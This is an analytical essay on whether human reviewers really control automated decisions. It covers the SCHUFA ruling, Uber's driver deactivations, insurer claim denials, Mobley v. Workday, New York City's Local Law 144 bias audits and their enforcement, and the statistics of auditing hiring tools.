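In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled against SCHUFA, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score because it was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its method, and the bank, which might have that duty, generally would not know the method.

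A similar argument could apply to the vendor that gave the rejected applicant a score of 64, if the shop chain draws strongly on the vendor's scores. But someone would first have to establish that it does. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on a factual finding about banks. The CJEU took that finding from the German court without testing it.

The finding is also less conclusive than it looks, because the judgment does not compare banks' decisions with those they would have made without the score. The share of low-scoring customers whom banks refuse is an agreement rate, and a bank might have refused many of the same people after looking at their income and debts. SCHUFA's description of itself as a mere supplier of information was still unconvincing, since banks presumably pay for the scores because they use them. But another credit agency could accept the ruling in full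 and argue that its own customers give scores less weight.

### Uber's reviewers

The dispute over Uber's drivers was more directly about what human reviewers did. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021* and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software flagged suspicious behaviour and that two employees of its risk team then had to agree before the company closed an account. In March 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that people were involved.

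The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that conclusion in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber said that staff in Cracow had investigated each case by hand, but the drivers in the case had lost their accounts without anyone hearing their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

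The appeal court asked Uber for evidence that its staff's work could make a difference, and Uber could not supply it. The court did not have to find that Uber had invented its procedure. In linked rulings on Uber and a rival, Ola, it also rejected both companies' attempts to withhold explanations as trade secrets. Faragher (2023) reported in *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers* that another Amsterdam court ordered Uber in October 2023 to pay drivers €584,000 for failing to comply with the appeal court's order, plus €4,000 for each further day.

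In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions and giving drivers too little information, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, according to *Automated decisions*, a summary by the French regulator, the CNIL.

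Uber disputes part of this and plans to appeal. It says it never automated permanent removals and removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The CNIL's list also doesn't include permanent removals for fraud, the type of decision the appeal court ruled on in 2023, so its findings don't simply confirm that judgment. The extent of human review at Uber remains partly in dispute eight years after the period began.

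Even a 2% chance each year of a fine as large as Uber's €825 million would cost a company €16.5 million a year on average, far more than most audits. But Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's fine was the second-largest yet under the GDPR, so a shop chain could reasonably expect a much smaller one. The fine also came four years after the end of the period the regulator examined.

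### Doctors who sign refusals

American health insurers also say that people make the decisions, in their case doctors. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna said the process was a simple way to speed up payments and did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment.

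When the news organisation ProPublica published its findings and the company's reply, no court had tested either. If the timings are right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' files. That would be strong evidence that they relied on the software, but weaker evidence about whether the refusals were correct, since the software may have applied a rule that most doctors would accept.

UnitedHealth, another insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They also allege an error rate of about 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. That figure may well overstate the program's errors, because few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases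 than the rest. UnitedHealth says the program guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The contract claim bears on reliance because UnitedHealth told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the company broke that promise, but the families can now try to show that it did.

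### Mobley's case against Workday

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time. Four other applicants over 40 joined his lawsuit, and each reports submitting hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews. They allege that Workday's recommendations disadvantage older people.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. She relied mainly on the allegations, as courts do at this stage, and did not find that the software discriminated. The number of people affected could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period.

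Workday argued that the applicants' situations differed too much, partly because each employer decides whether to use the AI features. The judge replied that the applicants all shared the question of whether the system disadvantages older people, regardless of how much weight each employer gives its recommendations. She also treated having to compete on unequal terms as an injury in itself. Her reasoning let the case go forward without any finding on reliance. The applicants must still show that the software caused the disparity, which will be hard if recruiters mostly ignored the ratings. Workday can also ask the judge to break up the collective after both sides exchange more evidence.

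Borhani (2025) noted in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* that it was still unclear in October 2025 whether the software had produced measurable disparities, or whether human oversight had reduced or worsened them. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from their lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb. Workday had argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as HR Dive reported, but the judge refused to dismiss the claim on 6 March 2026. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought the order changed little, as she wrote in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The case was still pending in late April, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven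 Hiring Tools* (2026).

### The case for trusting companies

These disputes show that a company's account can be wrong, but not how often, because all of them began with someone who felt wronged. People don't sue over a recruiter who reads every application and forms her own view. Many recruiters probably do work that way, particularly for senior jobs with few applicants.

Presuming bad faith would also cause problems. If a law treated every employer with scoring software as though it followed the scores, the chain that reads its applications would pay for the same audit as the chain that sorts them by score. It would then have less reason to keep paying recruiters to read 400 applications. The expense would be hardest on small employers, because the price of an audit doesn't fall in proportion to the number of people they hire. Some might drop software that treated applicants more evenly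 than their managers do.

These are good reasons not to assume that companies are lying, but weaker reasons to accept a company's account without evidence. A tax office asks for receipts from people it has no reason to suspect, and the Amsterdam appeal court asked Uber for something similar. It is fair to put this burden on the company because it can keep records of its reviewers' work and a rejected applicant cannot. For the reading chain, a log of which applications its recruiters opened would be an inexpensive start. The log wouldn't prove that the recruiters made up their own minds, but the sorting chain could not produce one like it.

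## What happened when New York City required yearly audits?

On 5 July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Few employers published an audit. The law applies only to employers that give the software's scores enough weight, and employers decide that themselves, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the employers that didn't publish one broke the law.

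### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening people for jobs or promotions in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The auditor must compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. If the tool selects or sorts people, the auditor calculates selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, a threshold that may be far from the employer's cut-off.

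Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with these rates, the impact ratios, the number of applicants and the source of the data. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the website's jobs page is enough. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the city's rule implementing the law does not require employers to offer one.

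Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no passing score. In an example from the city's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of Hispanic men score above the median, compared with a quarter of Asian women, for an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking the law, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. Local Law 144 relies on publicity instead. *Null Compliance* describes the reasoning that applicants will avoid biased tools and employers will fear federal enforcement, and that both pressures will create a market for fairer software.

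Employers that break the law can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. That figure assumes a single tool and leaves out failures to give notice, which are separate violations. If complying cost $50,000 a year, as in the invented example of the shop chain, even that maximum fine would make compliance cheaper only if the yearly chance of getting it exceeded about 9%.

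### Which tools the law covers

An employer needs an audit only if its tool meets four conditions. The tool must make a prediction or classification, with a computer choosing at least some of the inputs and their weights. Its output must be simplified, such as a score, label, ranking or recommendation. Software that only transcribes interviews therefore does not count. The employer must use that output in deciding who advances, and the output must "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making.

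The statute leaves that last phrase undefined. In its final rule of April 2023, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed it to cases where the employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

| How a recruiter uses the score | Does the final rule cover it? | Reason |
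|---|---|---|
| Opens only the 20 highest-scoring applications out of 400 | Yes | The score alone rules out the other 380 |
| Counts the score as 40%, the CV as 30% and a questionnaire as 30% | Yes | The score outweighs each of the others |
| Counts the score as 40%, a work sample as 45% and the CV as 15% | No | The work sample weighs more |
| Plans to invite an applicant, then sees a 64 and rejects her | Yes | The score overrules the recruiter's conclusion |
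| Moves an applicant from "definitely invite" to "invite if there is room" after seeing a 64 | Probably not | The score modifies the conclusion without overruling it |

These are readings of the rule's wording, not court rulings, but they show how much influence a score can have without bringing an employer under the law. In the third row, a score that counts for 40% could still reverse many decisions. Most hiring also doesn't use such exact percentages. A recruiter who goes by overall impression has no weights to look up, so the second case is hard to prove or disprove.

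The department's first draft, in September 2022, would also have covered the last row, because its third case was using the score "to overrule or modify" other conclusions. The department published a second draft that December, explaining that it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused", and the final rule contains only "overrule". Employers and vendors were the obvious beneficiaries of the change. Employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups all sent comments, but the department did not attribute the change to any of them in its explanation.

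The research institute Data & Society wanted a broader definition. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argued that the council had meant to cover tools that substantially assist human judgement, while the proposed rule seemed to cover only tools that replace it entirely or predominantly. Employers typically use such tools to narrow the pool of applicants, and people still make the final choice, so the institute suspected that the rule would leave most job seekers scored by algorithms unprotected.

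The statute gives this objection some support. It excludes tools that do not even "support" a decision, such as junk email filters and calculators, so the council seems to have had a wide range of software in mind. The department still had to give "substantially" some meaning, and it could not have done that with a rule covering every score that a recruiter glances at. But keeping the words "or modify" would have been a modest way to cover cases where a score only slightly influences a recruiter.

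Data & Society had more success with the technical part of the definition, which it also considered too narrow. The September draft covered only models whose developers had refined them with training and testing data or a similar method. The final rule dropped that condition. The department also tightened the rules on auditors. In the September draft's worked example, the vendor audited its own tool. The final rule excludes any auditor who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who works for or has a significant financial interest in the vendor or an employer using it.

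### What researchers found on employers' websites

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for the audits and notices. The *Null Compliance* team listed 568 employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers already known to have posted audits. The team then removed companies far from New York and drew a random sample of 391. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer, as a determined applicant might, and also checked its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

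| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leans towards graduate jobs, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or shops. Including employers already known to have posted audits probably raised the count. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

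The researchers warn against concluding that 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use scoring software. It may never have heard of the law, have decided that the law does not cover it, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have had an audit done and kept the result private, or posted it where nobody would find it. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which from their websites.

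The researchers called this condition "null compliance". It means that the public cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit has broken the law. If the two shop chains were in New York and neither posted an audit, the reading chain would probably be within the law, while the sorting chain would almost certainly be breaking it. A researcher could count the employers that had complied, but could not calculate a rate of non-compliance, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

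Employers' replies suggest that many audits were missing because of how employers interpreted the law. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another employer had published an audit beneath a long disclaimer claiming that the law did not cover its software. Several had posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on software, but this does not exempt them, because relying solely on the score is only one of the three cases the law covers. The replies are a weak guide to the other employers because there were only 26 and employers with something to hide were presumably less likely to answer.

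The low count could also mean that few employers rely on scores heavily enough to meet the law's narrow definition, so few need an audit. Surveys suggest that many employers use AI in hiring, but they do not measure whether the score outweighs every other criterion. The public evidence does not show whether this or widespread evasion explains the low count.

### What auditors said

The audits that employers published were very favourable. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But people in the audit industry, interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), said that in their experience many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below it. Several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it.

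Auditors gain business when people believe that hiring tools are biased, so their estimate of the whole market deserves some caution. Their accounts of audits that clients did not post are more persuasive, because they describe what particular clients did and those clients had a clear motive. Damages in a discrimination lawsuit could far exceed the city's fines, so a lawyer might well advise an employer that breaking Local Law 144 was the smaller risk. One employer had removed an audit from its website before the students began their search. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the employer did not answer the researchers' questions and may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

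Auditors also have limited access to the systems they audit. Most employers lease their software, and the law puts duties only on employers because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the model's workings or training data, so the auditor has to work with whatever the vendor will supply.

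The city's rule allows a vendor to pool several employers' data for one audit. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The 18 audits that employers had posted included only 13 different reports. *Null Compliance* interprets the rule as requiring each employer to publish a unique report, but under the department's notice, employers using the same tool "may rely on the same bias audit". Pooling makes audits cheaper and samples larger, but an applicant who reads a company's audit may learn little about that company.

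Even with good data, the rule leaves auditors a lot of room for interpretation. It permits invented or borrowed test data when an employer has too little of its own for a "statistically significant" audit, but sets no minimum amount. It also defines a selection rate as the share of a group that either moves forward in hiring or receives a particular label from the tool. One auditor could count the women who got an interview, and another could count the women the software labelled a "strong match". Both would be following the rule, but only the first count would depend on the recruiters.

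The rule also does not require the auditor to check whether the employer relies on the score enough for the law to apply. BABL AI, for instance, left that question open in its HackerRank audit. An employer that decides the law does not apply may never hire an auditor.

### How the city enforced the law

The department was reluctant to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The council had passed the law in the last weeks of a previous mayor's term, and that administration had provided no new resources to enforce it. Mayuga said the department had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

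Six months later the state comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. He called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff rang 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

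The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

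The 17 remain potential violations because nobody has fully investigated them, and a single company could account for more than one. Still, a gap this wide in a review of public documents suggests that the department was not checking them closely. A more serious limitation is that the department chose the 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published audits, so its review could find defective audits but could not identify companies that had failed to publish one.

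The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because it relied mainly on complaints, and applicants rarely know that software has scored them. Most of the test calls were also misrouted. The department also cited its limited resources, which is a fairer defence. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the software, which could reveal something about how recruiters use the scores.

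The department declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller's staff had flagged, so the problem of null compliance largely remains. Better handling of complaints will not expose an employer that has wrongly decided the law does not apply, unless someone inside the company reports it.

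### What changed in 2026

The department got a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, after Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026. Levine had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first months, which included a settlement of more than $5 million over delivery workers' pay and a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. The law firm does not list Local Law 144 among the department's cases or priorities.

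By the autumn, AI had become a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine planned to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early concerns and says the department has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Firms that sell compliance advice have a reason to emphasise risk, but the extra staff would at least weaken the department's argument that it lacks resources.

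There is less evidence that the department has kept its promises on Local Law 144. Cunningham and Witt (2026) still wrote in late August, in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, that compliance could tighten quickly "if DCWP implements the audit's recommendations". That month, the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed the failures people could report and included an online complaint form. The only educational events on the page had taken place in May 2023, before enforcement began, and it named no employer that the department had penalised.

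The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including in hiring. It uses Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool and adds no duties for private employers.

Levine may be able to demand an employer's records, which the Cornell students could not do. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. It is less clear that he can use them to look for violations of Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* found no proactive investigatory powers in the law itself, but the comptroller concluded that the department could enforce it without waiting for complaints. If the comptroller is right, the department could pick employers that have posted nothing and ask each how many applications its recruiters opened.

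## What must an audit measure to show how a system affects people?

New York City's bias audits rely on one calculation, the impact ratio. Auditors need it, but a tool with a good ratio can still harm people. Chance can change the ratio a lot in small groups, and a good average can hide large gaps in particular jobs. The ratio also leaves out applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded. It doesn't show whether the score predicts good work, or what happened to applicants before and after the software scored them.

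### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to one of the shop chains, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women go forward. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This is exactly the four-fifths threshold, and if one fewer woman had gone forward, the ratio would be below it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues use the same figures in *Auditing the Audits* to explain New York's rule.

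An auditor therefore needs to know how easily chance could have produced the gap. The usual check is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between the two selection rates by the gap that would be typical if both groups had the same chance of passing. The first step is to find the selection rate for everyone together, which is 90 out of 200, or 0.45. Then

z = (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.4

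By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large only about one time in twenty. Chance produces a z of 1.4 or more about one time in six, so the auditor can't rule out chance here. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and 500 men and 400 women went forward, the ratio would still be 0.8, but z would be about 4.5, which chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries.

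The same formula gives the smallest gap that an auditor could call significant for a group of a given size. If half the men pass, the results are:

| Applicants in each group | Most women who can pass if the gap is to be significant | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 36 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 456 | 0.91 |

In a group of 20, even a ratio of 0.5 could be due to chance. This problem occurs often in New York's audits because they divide applicants by both sex and race, which makes the groups smaller.

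A fixed threshold fails in large groups too. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and 50% of the men and 45% of the women pass, the ratio is 0.9, which looks acceptable. But z is about 7, and 500 more women would have gone forward at the men's rate. For this reason, Ferrara (2026) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, that auditors should test hypotheses instead of comparing a single figure with a threshold. He uses different tests for large and small groups, and for each group he calculates the smallest disparity that the data could reveal. Auditors could adopt that last step with almost no extra work. Readers who see "no significant difference" for 20 applicants should know that the audit was very unlikely to detect a difference in a group that small.

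### How pooling hides harm

When an auditor pools applicants from many employers, opposite gaps in different jobs can cancel out. In this invented example, one tool screens applicants for two kinds of job:

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Warehousing | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
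| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

The tool puts Black applicants at a disadvantage in finance and white applicants at a disadvantage in warehousing, even though the pooled ratio shows no disparity. Both gaps are statistically significant, with z about 2.9. The advantage for Black applicants in warehousing does not help a Black applicant who wanted the finance job.

Pooling results across jobs can also show a racial gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job passes 20% of applicants and another passes 60%, with no difference by race in either. If 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the first job and only 20 of 100 white applicants do, then 28 Black applicants and 52 white applicants pass overall, and the ratio of their pass rates is 0.54. So employers also have a reason to want separate results for each job.

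The best evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from Pymetrics, the vendor whose models Northeastern University had examined earlier. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, under an agreement that gave the vendor no veto over their findings. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. A model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

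When the researchers pooled all the data, the tool recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below the 0.8 threshold. Pymetrics had published similar pooled results.

The researchers then examined each position separately, counting it as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. Some results in 772 tests will be significant by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which left 82 positions (10.6%). For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 5.3%.

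The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. (These are shares of applications in the paper, but the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives them as shares of applicants.) If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most successful group in each affected position, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

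Grouping positions by broad occupation wasn't enough to reveal the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although one in six of the positions tested showed adverse impact. This happened even though Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it, and the seven models that Northeastern examined did have such a constraint built in. A model that passes its test during development can evidently still produce a large gap among the people who later apply.

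The finding is limited to one vendor with an unusual method, and the researchers didn't know what employers did with the recommendations. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. More than half the positions had too few applicants of known race to test, which is the main argument for pooling results across jobs. An employer that hires three accountants a year, for example, will never have enough applicants for a meaningful test of that job alone. It makes sense to publish the pooled result beside the results for each job, and to identify the jobs that had too few applicants to judge.

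New York City's rule allows employers to publish results from the same pooled audit. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own example of a vendor's audit appears to merge all employers and positions into one calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures for some groups in several employers' audits. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all published results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue's tools.

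### Applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded

An auditor can group people by race and sex only if they have disclosed them, and many don't. In the Pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the harm, because some affected applicants are missing from the count and some positions had too few applicants of known race to test. They are right about the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low, because applicants who disclose their race may differ from those who don't.

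Gerchick and colleagues offer a simple way to show how much the missing people could matter. Take the applicants in one group who passed, and suppose that everyone of unknown race or sex belongs to that group. If all the unknown applicants failed, the group's selection rate is as low as it could be. If they all passed, it is as high as it could be:

passed ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (passed + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

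Suppose 40 of 100 women passed, the men's pass rate was 0.5, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The published impact ratio would be 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. But the women's true pass rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, if all 50 were women who failed, or as high as 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6, if all 50 were women who passed. Dividing these rates by 0.5 gives impact ratios of 0.53 and 1.2, so the data are compatible with either serious harm to women or an advantage for them.

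These are extreme cases. The 50 unknown applicants are unlikely to all be women, and the method keeps the men's rate at 0.5 even though some of the 50 are probably men. An auditor can usually calculate a narrower range, because the software scored these applicants too and the employer knows how many passed. If 25 of the 50 passed and the men's rate stays at 0.5, the women's ratio must lie between 0.64 and 1.04. New York requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out for lack of data, but not how many of those applicants passed. Reporting that number too would narrow the range considerably.

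### What New York's published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting the audit reports that employers and vendors posted under Local Law 144. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs.

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. For the audits that gave the number missing, the researchers calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption that those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. The researchers doubt that the milder assumption holds, and the audits don't contain enough information to determine the true figure.

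About a sixth of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. With random scores, every group will do about equally well, whatever the tool does to real people. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. An audit like this provides no information about the tool's effects, even though it satisfies a requirement to have an audit.

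Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found only nine such ratios among 386, but it counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit typically contains a ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, so it counts toward the 53% even if only one of its twenty or more ratios is low. Some low ratios will also be chance results in very small groups. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men and women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group passed at less than four-fifths of the rate of a white group.

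The audits were often hard to interpret for more basic reasons. The researchers could not tell which job the tool was for in 62% of the audits, or when the employer had first used it in 86%. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the ratio compares each group with the most successful one. Most of these errors came from how one auditor combined data.

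The rule uses the median score instead of the employer's cut-off, which can also hide a large gap. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the sorting chain, and 100 of each score above the median. The official impact ratio is 1. But if the recruiter opens only 20 applications, 15 from men and 5 from women, then women's applications are opened at a third of the rate of men's, and the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores, which would reveal this gap even if the auditor didn't know every employer's cut-off.

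### Whether the score predicts good work

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) says the test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Gerchick and Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union point out that New York's audits don't address this question.

It isn't obvious that even a sophisticated hiring tool picks good applicants. To build a model for a client, Pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees and trained the model to distinguish them from random people in its database. The differences the model learns may have something to do with doing the job well, but they may also reflect whom the employer used to hire. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked them, so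 their study can't settle whether the models picked well.

An auditor can check whether scores predict job performance by comparing the scores of people who were hired with their performance after a year, as rated by managers who never saw the scores. But the employer has no performance records for the people it rejected, so nobody can find out how they would have done. Interviewing a few low-scoring applicants, chosen at random, would help, though many employers would resist spending time on them.

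If the EEOC rescinds its part of the Uniform Guidelines, American employers will also lose official guidance on how to do these checks. The agency has sent its plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reports a projected effective date of January 2027 and adds that, according to the EEOC, other agencies could still interpret the guidelines as before.

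### Mistakes that fall on one group

Two groups can pass at the same rate while the tool makes far more mistakes about one of them. Suppose half of the 100 men and half of the 100 women who apply are well qualified:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Unqualified | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| All | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The impact ratio is 1, but a qualified man has a 90% chance of passing and a qualified woman only 60%. The women who pass will also do worse in the job on average than the men who pass, which may convince managers that women are weaker candidates. An auditor would find the gap in pass rates by comparing error rates for men and women. That comparison requires an independent measure of who is qualified, so it faces the same difficulty as checking predictions.

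Ferrara describes another kind of bias that equal selection rates can hide. A tool might give women too much credit for one thing and too little for another, so that the errors balance in the totals while particular women lose out. To detect this, he and his co-authors broke each score down into the contribution of each piece of information about the applicant, then trained a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions alone. If it predicts better than chance, the tool is reaching its scores in different ways for different groups. That could have an innocent explanation, such as a real difference in experience, so an auditor would need to check which contributions made the prediction possible.

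A low impact ratio can have an innocent explanation. If a hospital needs nurses with a certain qualification and a smaller share of applicants from one group have it, that group's selection rate will be lower. Comparing people with the same relevant qualifications is more informative. An auditor can use the impact ratio to decide what to investigate, and the employer then has to explain what the auditor finds.

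### Groups the audit leaves out

Gerchick and Akselrod object that New York's audits do not cover disability, age, pregnancy and other grounds on which employers have long discriminated. For example, such an audit would contain nothing about Derek Mobley's claim that Workday's software disadvantages older applicants.

Age is easy to add, because employers can often work it out from dates in an application. Disability is harder because few applicants disclose one, and disabilities differ so much that a single selection rate for all disabled people would mean little. For example, a timed game could seriously hinder someone with a tremor but not someone who is deaf. An auditor would learn more by having people with various conditions try the tool, and by checking whether applicants can get an alternative and how those who asked for one fared.

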